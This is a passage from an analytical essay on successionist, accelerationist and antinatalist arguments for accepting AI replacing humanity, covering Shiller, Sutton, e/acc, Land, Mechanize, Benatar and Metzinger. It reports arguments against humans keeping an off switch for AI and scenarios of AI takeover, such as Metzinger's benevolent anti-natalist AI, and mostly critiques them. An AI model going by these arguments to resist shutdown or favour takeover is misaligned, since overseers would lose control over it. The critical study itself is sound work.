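Barnett rejects speciesism, and successionists often accuse their opponents of it. The best-known case is a quarrel between Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued at a birthday party for Musk in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats his account from the Wall Street Journal. According to Vox, Page thought that people should let digital minds take over, and he accused Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. A remark remembered from a party is weak evidence of Page's reasons, but others in the industry seem to share the sentiment. The technologist Jaron Lanier told the Journal that some people in the industry regard favouring humans over AI as the symptom of "a reprehensible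 mind virus".

Whether the charge of speciesism is fair depends on why someone prefers humans. If Musk would give an AI less weight even if it could think, love and suffer exactly as he does, Page has a point. If he doubts that the AI would feel anything, or objects to a machine taking power from people alive now, he may not be a speciesist.

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, gives the impartial case in full. It has four premises:

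1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
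4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle. His defense starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to seriously damage the climate for our own economic gain. Explaining why is difficult, because a better policy would have led to different people being born. The people who suffer from a ruined climate would never have existed under that policy, so if their lives are worth living, the bad policy hasn't made them worse off. If it is still wrong, the reason must be that it brings about a generation with low well-being when a happier one could have existed instead. People then have the same reason to choose the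 happier generation when the choice is between humans and artificial creatures. Shiller also argues that a reason to avoid harming the future has to be balanced by a reason to benefit it. Most large policies do some of both, and without that balance people might have to reject policies that do far more good than harm.

Shiller favors human extinction, but he rules out forcing replacement on living people against their wishes, and nobody would have to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that this would be the good and decent thing to do, not that people have an obligation to do it or that anyone should be stopped from having natural children. His argument doesn't justify an AI takeover, because a takeover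 happens against human wishes.

Shiller answers several objections. To those who would rather improve humans than replace them, he says that designing new creatures without our flaws will probably be easier than repairing human bodies, which weren't designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He agrees with those who say that struggle and imperfection can give life depth, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and says designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles were best for them. If diversity matters, he thinks artificial creatures could be more varied than humans, and a few small human communities could also survive.

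This last reply won't satisfy people who think that existing things can deserve to survive even when something better could replace them. A reader in the discussion of *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds and walkways, mushrooms light the way at night and the wolves never attack people. The reader would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace every other one. Many people feel this way about humanity. Shiller finds the attachment understandable but thinks no weighty reason supports it. The comparison is also imperfect, since natural forests already exist, whereas the humans he would replace haven't been born yet.

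The most serious objection is that the artificial creatures might not be conscious. If they weren't, people would be giving up humanity's future for machines with no well-being. Shiller assumes they would be conscious and argues for this only briefly. He reasons that artificial systems are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so it should eventually be possible to build creatures that act as we do. When an animal behaves like us because of similar mental processes, we conclude that it has similar experiences, and he would extend that reasoning to machines. But today's chatbots talk like people largely because companies trained them on human writing, so their talk of joy or pain isn't enough to show that similar processes produce it.

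Shiller agrees that it is very reasonable to doubt we could ever know that artificial minds exist. He replies that this doubt does not affect the moral question, and that someone who rejects replacement only for this reason might have to reconsider as people learn more about minds. That is true, but extinction is irreversible, so until people know more, the doubt is a strong reason for them not to replace themselves.

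Shiller's second premise needs as much attention as the first, because an engineer who can build creatures that are reliably caring, wise and free of human vices has largely solved the problem of giving AI good goals, which Bales regards as unsolved. Someone who accepts Shiller's whole argument therefore has no reason to think well of a misaligned AI, and some reason to work on alignment. He also suggests that sceptics who can't accept the conclusion should work out which premise to give up.

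### Sutton's case for preparing

Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. In talks and interviews, he has argued that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He says humanity has no single government or shared view about how the world should be run. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. He also argues that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that the future will belong to AI, or to humans whom AI has enhanced.

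Sutton thinks people should be comfortable with the forecast these premises support, though someone could accept it with dread. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that reports his view that if AI becomes smarter than people, and can therefore become more powerful, there is no reason why it shouldn't. He compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He thinks people simply assume that they should be able to control AI.

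The comparison with children has some force if AI systems are moral patients. Turning one off might then wrong it, and Sutton is right that many discussions of control overlook this. But societies restrain grown children who endanger others, by arresting them if necessary, and no child grows up able to overpower everyone else. Parents can do without an off switch partly because the police exist. Christiano's comparison of AI with an automated corporation is a useful corrective, since nobody thinks it cruel to want to be able to shut down a company.

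Sutton's position is weakest on whether living people would have to agree. When the Journal's writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said, according to Slashdot, that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people's objection to being killed doesn't depend on their DNA being sacred, since they would object just as strongly if the killers were human.

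The closest his argument comes to a reply is its premise that humanity has no shared view. If nobody can speak for everyone, perhaps nobody can refuse succession on everyone's behalf, but then AI researchers, whose work would bring it about, can't accept it on everyone's behalf either. Shiller avoids this difficulty by leaving the choice to each person. The replacement he proposes might therefore never be complete, since some people would go on having human children and he wouldn't stop them.

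## Indifference because AI replacement seems inevitable or natural

Shiller asks people to choose their successors. Others think people have little choice, and Sutton's forecast that AI will succeed humanity leans toward this view. Someone who believes this doesn't need to argue that AI would do better than humans, because they expect AI to replace humans whether or not anyone approves.

### The thermodynamic argument

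Accelerationists think people should speed up technological development. The best-known branch today is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, named in 2022. Jezos set out its basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, which is energy able to do useful work, and turns it into entropy. Jezos takes this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation.
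2. Life began this way. Evolution is a special case, since creatures that copy themselves use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence does the same job more quickly, by finding patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states do it on a larger scale, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations, and people should help the process along, whether biology or something else carries the intelligence.

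Jezos thinks consciousness must move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is. He expects later generations to see attachment to the human form as we see the belief that the sun circles the Earth. He also tells people not to worry about successors that feel nothing, because he expects conscious intelligence to outcompete unconscious intelligence. If true, this would answer the main objection to Shiller, but Jezos only asserts it.

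The first three steps describe what happens, and the fourth adds a recommendation that they don't support. Jezos says e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", and one of his readers replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains how the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger living things. Even if his science is accurate, it gives her no reason to go untreated.

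*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a further difficulty in passing: someone thrown from an aeroplane doesn't get to decide whether to obey gravity. If the tendency Jezos describes were that strong, it wouldn't need a movement to support it, and if it does need support, people can choose not to give it.

Lasting longest doesn't make a value right, since a cruel empire can outlast its gentler neighbours. So even if cultures that value growth will outlast the others, as a defender of e/acc might answer, that wouldn't show that the values e/acc recommends are right.

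Jezos does offer a better premise, but only conditionally, writing that *if* one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe, staying anchored to the human form is counterproductive. The recommendation makes sense given that goal, but it then rests on a claim about what is valuable, much like Faggella's, and people can reject that claim without denying any physics.

### What England's physics claims

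England developed the idea with two colleagues. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, start from an equation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that it happens in reverse:

probability of the forward path ÷ probability of the reverse path = exp(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that releases a lot of heat will almost never run backwards. As billiard balls roll to a stop, friction warms the cloth. For the balls to retrace their paths, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat in a series of perfectly timed kicks.

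The three physicists use this to compare two possible outcomes for the same matter when an outside source keeps feeding it energy. An outcome is more likely, other things being equal, if:

- more microscopic arrangements of the matter count as that outcome;
- the matter can reach it easily from where it started, in the time available;
- the matter releases more heat on average along the way;
- the amount of heat varies less from one occasion to the next.

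Jezos's argument relies only on the average heat. But Perunov and colleagues deny that the path with the highest average is the likely one, since large variations can cancel the advantage. They also show how modest the effect can be, using a model with one particle and three positions in a row. From the middle, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. When an outside force makes the energy of the left-hand position and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together, the particle hops left more often, and those hops release heat. But a system can also release a lot of heat while returning to where it began.

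England's theory is far from a theory of civilisation. It applies to matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while something outside does work on it. The Earth qualifies, because sunlight arrives and heat leaves. The universe as a whole doesn't, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. The LessWrong critic, who finds no mistake in England's derivation, adds that even on a planet, dissipation is a poor guide to whether life will arise. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare ground. Mercury takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does and has no life. Predicting whether a planet will produce life still requires studying its chemistry.

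Physicists, including England, have been cautious about the idea. Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, warn that general results in this field often depend on very rare events whose probabilities experiments can't measure. A reader of the LessWrong critique quotes a 2015 paper in which England wrote that dissipative adaptation should by that point seem "too simple an idea to be true". *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes the concept as "still somewhat controversial". Allison Eck interviewed Harvard biologist Jeremy Gunawardena for Nautilus' *How Do You Say “Life” in Physics?* (2016). He was "not convinced", and thought England was hoping to see life emerge as a physical necessity without having to think about the chemistry. Eck also reports that England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded.

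Even if matter did tend towards whatever dissipates the most energy, that would not be a reason to speed up the process. For example, nobody thinks we should start forest fires because they turn stored energy into heat much faster than living forests do.

### Land and the optimists who admire him

The philosopher Nick Land gave up on humanity decades before e/acc existed, and for different reasons. In *The no-human future* (2026), Vincent Lê argues that Land changed positions in pursuit of a single aim, which was to attack humans' narcissistic habit of treating the universe as though it revolved around them. In the late 1980s Land thought a revolution against capitalism was the best way to do this. By 1993 he thought capitalism itself would do it better, because its constant innovation was likely to produce a superintelligence that would make human minds look limited and accidental. He and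 Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in 1995, and its members spread these ideas through art, music and fiction as well as philosophy.

The theorist Benjamin Noys introduced the term "accelerationism" later, in 2010, to criticise the wish to radicalise capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". White supremacist terrorists have since adopted the term for their plan to bring down society, which is unrelated to Land's hopes for AI.

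Land thinks people can't steer the process. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* classes his theory as historical determinism. In his account, capital breaks up every stable form of social life, and every attempt to direct it beyond capitalism ends up feeding it. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land expects people to be too slow even to think about the process coherently. He also welcomes the result, to which he thinks people can contribute only by getting out of the way. A later passage of Lê's essay, reprinted in Science and Culture Today, says Land finds joy in his vision that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

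On Lê's reading, Land values a knowledge of reality free of human illusions, so he doesn't need AI to be kinder or happier than we are. He may be right that the universe doesn't revolve around us, but a person can fully accept that and still object to being killed. If technology is moving too fast for people to think about it, that sounds like a reason to slow it down, unless one already agrees with Land that nobody can.

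The commercial optimism that now goes by the same name is almost the opposite. The investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. But in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Lê quotes, Andreessen calls the "techno-capital machine" perhaps the most pro-human thing there is and says, "It serves us." He wants faster technological progress because he expects it to end poverty and solve other human problems. Even Jezos describes only parts of e/acc, himself included, as post-humanist.

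Many accelerationists, then, are not indifferent to human survival. They expect AI to serve people, and they would have every reason to change their minds if they learned that it was going to kill people instead, whereas Land would not. Safety researchers disagree with Andreessen mainly about what AI will do, so evidence about how AI systems behave could settle some of that disagreement, but it would settle little of their disagreement with Land.

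### Whether anyone could stop it

The most careful version of the claim that humans can't control AI's course comes from people who are optimistic about humanity's prospects. Matthew Barnett, whose utilitarian argument about misaligned AI came up earlier, founded the startup Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil to help automate human work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor.

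Their evidence comes from the history of invention. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. After more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies, much as the Spanish did. They conclude that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody will soon make it.

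They think the same holds for AI that replaces workers entirely. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect companies that use the robots to beat those that don't, and countries that refuse advanced AI to fall far behind.

The obvious counterexamples to inevitability are technologies that people did restrain. Barnett and colleagues reply that the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Their argument is plausible, and a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI probably would be harder than a ban on cloning. But if nuclear power and cloning are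 poor comparisons, few cases remain to learn from. Some of the other failures they cite, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, involved a single country trying to keep a technology to itself, so they are poor evidence about what many countries could do together.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is inevitable, an inevitable outcome can still be bad. Everyone's parents will die, but people still grieve for them and pay doctors to delay their deaths. Barnett and colleagues seem to accept this, because they argue separately that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring enormous wealth, longer lives for billions of people now living and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Someone who uses their claim of inevitability to justify indifference to human extinction leaves out their argument that the future would be good.

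Such a person has also changed the subject, because the essay is about who does the work. AI could do every job while people still decided what the work was for. Critch's scenario of a gradual loss of control shows how AI doing every job might lead to people losing that control, but this would take further decisions by owners and governments, and the history of the telephone doesn't show how they would decide.

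If nothing could prevent an AI takeover, trying to prevent it would be wasted effort, and giving up wouldn't be complacent. But this argument requires showing that takeover itself is inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than that advanced AI will arrive. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can affect the timing, so can people who want a delay, and a few extra years could matter a great deal to those trying to solve the alignment problem.

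Their examples suggest that the form a technology takes is even less fixed. They treat it as a detail that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China. With AI, such details include the systems' goals and who can switch them off. Nuclear weapons spread, but no state has used one in war since 1945. Knowing that a technology will exist tells us little about whether people will survive it. This may be why *The Memetics of AI Successionism* recommends immediate scepticism towards anyone who claims to know the arc of history.

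### A model held back

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, gives some evidence about how much choice developers have. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November.

No law required the delay, so developers can choose to wait. The case is weaker evidence about the long run, because the delay lasted nine months, far less money depended on GPT-2 than on a leading model today, and two graduate students published their own replica of the full model in August 2019. Barnett and colleagues would predict roughly this, since they expect others to go ahead when one developer holds back. A longer delay would probably need agreement between companies, and perhaps between governments.

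Still, they wrote that the only real choice was to hasten the technology or wait for others to build it. OpenAI had already built GPT-2 and chose to withhold the full version while it watched for misuse of the smaller versions.

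## Misanthropic, antinatalist and suffering-focused reasons to accept extinction

Successionists and accelerationists mostly want a future with more intelligence, wealth, bliss or the like. Other thinkers accept human extinction, usually because they want to reduce harm or suffering. Misanthropes think humanity does more harm than good. Antinatalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Much of this literature isn't about AI, and several of these thinkers would have reason to dread an AI takeover.

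### Harm to animals and nature

The philosopher Todd May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, argues tentatively that extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He means tragedy in the theatrical sense, in which a character such as Oedipus or King Lear does serious wrong but keeps the audience's sympathy. The wrongs he lists include damaging ecosystems through climate change, taking over land that other species need and breeding vast numbers of animals for miserable lives on factory farms. He weighs these against the art, science and capacity for wonder that would disappear with us.

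May weighs human culture against the harm people do to animals by asking how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare. He thinks even one innocent person would be too many. If a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, hardly anyone would rescue the paintings before the visitors. He concludes that unless animals matter enormously less than people, culture can't make up for what humans do to them. He may be right about culture, but a world without humans would also lack their friendships and pleasures, which he hardly considers.

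May weighs human happiness later in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his book *Should We Go Extinct?*, saying that most people's lives contain more happiness than unhappiness. He also quantifies the harm to animals, estimating that a typical American eats about 22 pigs, 1,560 chickens and 65 cows in a lifetime. The figure for cows looks about ten times too high, since by his own count the country slaughters 32 million a year, or roughly one for every ten Americans. Correcting it would barely change the total, which is mostly chickens.

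*Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018), a reply to May's original essay, asks why humans shouldn't just stop destroying the world. In 2018 May saw no reason to think the harmful practices would diminish soon. In the later summary he thinks people could reduce factory farming and deforestation, though with difficulty, and leaves open whether humanity should die out. He raises the question mainly because he thinks it makes those reforms more urgent.

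The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight founded in 1991, asks people to stop having children so that the rest of the living world can recover. It doesn't want to force anyone.

In his Atlantic essay *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, the poet and critic Adam Kirsch sees a wider "revolt against humanity" in two groups that want little to do with each other. The group he calls Anthropocene anti-humanists is revolted by the destruction of nature and welcomes the end of human dominance, or of humans altogether. Transhumanists admire the science and technology that the anti-humanists blame, and want new forms of intelligence to take over from *Homo sapiens*. Kirsch thinks both groups ask humanity to sacrifice itself for something greater, and that this attracts people who are committed to science but want an absolute moral cause.

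The two groups also want very different things to happen after humans are gone. An anti-humanist who wants forests to grow back would not get that from an AI that covers the land with factories. The pollution in Critch's scenario of gradual takeover would also kill many animals. So someone who wants humans to disappear for nature's sake should care a lot about what would replace them.

In *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a New Atlantis review of Kirsch's book on the same subject, the reviewer complains that Kirsch finds no solid grounds for rejecting either group. Kirsch gives weight to humanity's eventual extinction, but the reviewer replies that nobody thinks an individual's mortality justifies suicide or murder. The reviewer also worries that a society that had made extinction its goal would still have to keep itself running, perhaps for generations, and that its members might see little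 point in the work.

### Dietrich's better machines

Eric Dietrich, in *After the Humans are Gone*, starts from the same harms as May but wants machines to take our place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are causing a mass extinction of other species, and they also treat one another very badly.
2. Much of this bad behaviour comes from evolution, so education alone won't remove it.
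3. Some human achievements, such as art and science, are worth preserving.
4. People could build machines that keep what is good about humanity and have no evolved tendency to do evil.
5. So people should build them and then, as he puts it, "exit, stage left".

For the second step, Dietrich cites a finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused. He compares this with langur monkeys, among which a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. But having a stepfather can be the best predictor of abuse even if the great majority of stepfathers never hurt anyone. An evolved tendency also doesn't set a fixed limit on behaviour. Dietrich points out that slavery, which whole societies accepted 150 years ago, is now illegal everywhere, although he adds that it is still widely practised.

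In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich explains how the machines would become moral. A growing child learns that other people have hopes and pains like its own, then realises that since it matters, they must matter too. Dietrich calls this the "Copernican turn", because the child stops seeing itself as the centre of the universe. He thinks humans have never completed the turn and that machines could do so instantly. He also expects any machine with human-level intelligence to be conscious, since he regards humans as conscious machines made of meat.

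The difficulty is getting a machine to make the turn. Dietrich accepts that many intelligent people are evil, so understanding that others feel pain isn't enough to make anyone care. He says making the turn produces sympathy but doesn't explain how an engineer would get a machine to make it. Like Shiller, he assumes someone will have solved the problem of giving AI good goals.

Dietrich spends more time on a different objection, from an imagined critic who says that machines raised on pure science would never feel awe. They would never have believed that thunder was a god, so they would be good stewards of the planet but would create no art or profound science. Dietrich calls this "Weinberg's Problem" after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. Dietrich answers that the machines would still face the problems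 of philosophy. They would be conscious without being able to explain why, and they would find that Plato and Aristotle had got stuck on some of the same questions. He expects this to fill them with wonder.

Even if he is right, it is unclear why humans would have to die out. Dietrich says that once the machines existed, our continued existence would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". But people don't live merely to keep art and science going until something better can take over, and machines as good as he describes could presumably protect other species from us without getting rid of us. He doesn't say how humans would die out, but he thinks the machines' moral superiority means they wouldn't kill us, so an AI that did kill us would not be morally superior by his standard.

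### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, the best-known living antinatalist, would object to human life even if people treated animals well. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

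The first row favours never existing. Benatar thinks the second row doesn't favour existing, because if someone never exists, nobody misses the pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm for anyone whose life contains any pain. He argues separately that people's lives are much worse than they believe. He thinks people should stop having children and let humanity die out. The Atlantic quotes him looking forward to the result: "Things will someday be the way they should be—there will be no people."

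To support the table, Benatar appeals to other judgements that many people share. We feel sad for people suffering in a distant country, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Most of us think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but we don't think couples have a duty to have happy children.

The second row is the weak point, because something good seems better than something merely "not bad". If it is, pleasure is an advantage of existing that could outweigh the pain. Benatar replies by comparing someone who often falls ill but recovers quickly with someone who never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for the first person, but the second is no worse off without it. The example works because quick recovery is useful only to people who fall ill. Pleasure seems different, since people can enjoy music without needing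 a cure for anything. Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, argues that Benatar's conclusion wouldn't follow even if the asymmetry were real.

Benatar also argues that a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting, just as a film can be bad enough that you wish you hadn't gone but not bad enough to walk out of. Once people exist, they have an interest in continuing to live, and death usually harms them. He therefore defends humanity dying out because nobody has children, but not because someone kills everyone.

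Some critics of antinatalism argue that if it would be better never to have lived, it would also be better to stop living, and that the wish to go on living is almost always irrational. But even if death would benefit people, it wouldn't follow that others may kill them against their will, just as doctors may not operate on competent patients who refuse, even when surgery would help.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

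Negative utilitarianism, which in its simplest form aims only to minimise suffering, is harder to reconcile with that limit. Karl Popper had suggested that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, a 1958 reply, R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, so negative utilitarianism would give the ruler a duty to use it, an act Smart considers wicked.

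Popper also wanted people to resist tyranny and tolerate the tolerant, and the ruler might well violate both principles. Smart answers that we oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer that misery after the weapon went off.

In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) doesn't deny that negative utilitarianism can require such killing, but he argues that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, can require it too. In one of his cases, someone can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right if the replacements would have even slightly more total well-being.

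Negative utilitarianism, despite its reputation for endorsing the destruction of the world, would condemn some takeovers that the more popular traditional utilitarianism would welcome. Suppose humanity's future would contain 50 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while the machines that killed and replaced us would have 1,000 of happiness and 100 of suffering. A traditional utilitarian would have to approve of the takeover because happiness minus suffering would rise from 30 to 900, while a negative utilitarian would have to object because suffering would rise from 20 to 100.

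Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to attack the public. He finds it much harder to justify killing people to make room for happier ones. Even if he is right, the police example does little to justify the actions of Smart's ruler, because the officer shoots only the attacker, while the ruler also kills the people in danger.

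Much here depends on whether happiness can ever make up for suffering. Knutsson even denies that positive well-being exists. He finds nothing above neutral in his own experiences, and says even his major accomplishments brought mainly relief. He recognises that others will describe their experiences differently and is unsure what more he could say to them. A person who does find joy in life has little reason to accept his description of it.

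His defence has at least partly persuaded one critic, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, though he offers new ones that he thinks have none. But a problem shared by both theories is still a problem, and someone who thinks it is simply wrong to kill everyone can reject both.

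Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer requires ending all sentient life. It replaces the focus on painful experience with a theory based on needs, of which the need not to suffer is only one. Knutsson's own moral outlook also has little in common with the ruler's. In a later essay, he says that people should focus on reducing severe suffering and behave well, and he considers it an advantage that his view is light on theory.

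### Metzinger's compassionate machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) gives the decision to an AI instead of a ruler. He imagines a superintelligence that knows far more than we do, reasons better about ethics, and is perfectly aligned with the values we gave it. By studying us, it discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they realise, and that evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them cling to life whether or not it is good for them. It notices that people already consider it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier, and concludes that our own deeper values favour minimising suffering. Since nobody suffers from not existing, it also concludes that future beings would be better off not existing, and "decides to act benevolently".

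Metzinger never says what the machine does next, though at the end he imagines it gently trying to persuade people to end life on this planet peacefully. It kills nobody in the essay, and he points out that antinatalists generally don't call for killing. If it used only persuasion and people freely stopped having children, there would be no takeover. But he predicts that humans would immediately declare war on such a machine.

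He presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast, and admits that its main factual premise could be false. Perhaps people could make it false through meditation, new drugs or brain-altering technology. The AI might help them do so and give them lives worth living, though he doubts it could also rescue all the wild animals.

Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the result depends on how the machine's makers told it to do ethics. If it inferred our values from our behaviour, it would see people trying to stay alive and would never conclude that they were biased. If it tried to work out what better-informed versions of ourselves would want, its makers would have to choose one of many ways to do that, and it might reach the antinatalist conclusion. Gloor thinks people might accept that conclusion if the machine could convince them by honest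 argument. If it couldn't, they would have reason to suspect that it had found only one of several possible interpretations of their values. He still thinks the idea of existence bias has some merit and that people should stay open to learning that they are wrong.

The scenario shows that a machine could be kind and still want humanity to end. It gives us no reason to think that such a machine would be right, or that a real AI that seized power would have good motives.

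### From accepting extinction to welcoming takeover

May and Benatar object to creating people, but neither defends killing everyone alive, which an AI takeover might do. May thinks that demanding the deaths of living people would cause great suffering to those who have much to lose, while people who are never born lose nothing. A takeover that left people alive might not end humanity, and an AI could even encourage them to have more children.

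An antinatalist also has to consider what comes after humans. Benatar's table applies to any being that can feel pleasure and pain, whatever it is made of. If an AI took over and filled space with a trillion conscious minds that each sometimes suffered, Benatar would have to count a trillion new harms and judge this far worse than a few more centuries of human births. Faggella hopes for successors that would spread consciousness as widely as possible, which on this view is close to the worst outcome.

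Metzinger has argued for many years for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because people could recklessly increase suffering in the universe, for instance by making huge numbers of copies of a mind that experiences its own existence as painful or humiliating. In *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, he calls for a ban on all AI research until people can make sure that conscious machines won't have "hellish lives".

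For people who care only about the total amount of suffering, the risk of multiplying it is the main reason to fear takeover. Knutsson cites Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, for the claim that artificial general intelligence is the only known technology highly likely to kill all humans. But Tomasik thinks extinction by AI is more likely than other forms of extinction to leave vastly more sentient beings in our place. An AI pursuing almost any goal might expand beyond Earth to gather resources and create sentient beings in the process. Knutsson thinks this risk of an astronomical increase in suffering counts against using AI to kill everyone, even from a negative utilitarian perspective. These claims about future AI are speculative, but a negative utilitarian would need to be quite confident that they were wrong before welcoming a takeover.

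Extinction might not even reduce suffering on Earth. May expects animal suffering to fall sharply without us, and on farms it would. But most wild animals have many offspring, most of which die young, often painfully. Tomasik argues that if only humans died out, there would be room for more of these animals. Magnus Vinding, another writer on reducing suffering, adds that surviving humans may one day help them. If all animals died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. But Knutsson notes that surviving humans might colonise space and spread suffering there. He considers it an open question whether another civilisation that later arose on Earth and colonised space would cause more suffering than we would.

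The hardest case for negative utilitarians is an AI that feels nothing, kills everyone painlessly, creates no new minds and prevents life from starting again. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters has no objection in principle to that outcome. Knutsson accepts that an agent might someday be confident enough about an AI's behavior for such killing to be optimal on either form of utilitarianism. But that confidence would be hard to justify about a misaligned AI, because if its makers were wrong about its goals, they could also be wrong about whether it would create minds that suffer.

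People with unusual goals also have practical reasons to cooperate with everyone else. Knutsson cites Tomasik for the view that compromise improves their chances of achieving what matters most to them. Anyone known to favour killing everyone would find few allies for, say, rules against cruelty to conscious machines. Knutsson also mentions a stranger argument, which is that a very large universe may contain many agents who reason as you do. Your decision to kill everyone for the sake of your values would then be some evidence that they will do equally drastic things for values you might hate.

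Gloor reaches a similar position in his reply to Metzinger on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to reduce suffering. Posts on the blog represent their writers' own views. He thinks people who prioritize reducing suffering should back an AI future that has the broadest possible support, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support probably rules out universal antinatalism. He is willing to tolerate some suffering in return, and thinks it would be very uncooperative to object to a utopia because its rock climbers sometimes felt afraid or had sore muscles. He suspects that people with his priorities would gain most from the safeguards, because near-perfect outcomes may be very unlikely and a failed attempt at utopia could turn out much worse than no attempt.

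## The case for handing power to aligned AI because human rulers are worse

Some supporters of handover want aligned AI to hold authority because they distrust the people who would otherwise hold it. Scott Alexander makes their case in *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026).

### Government as a service

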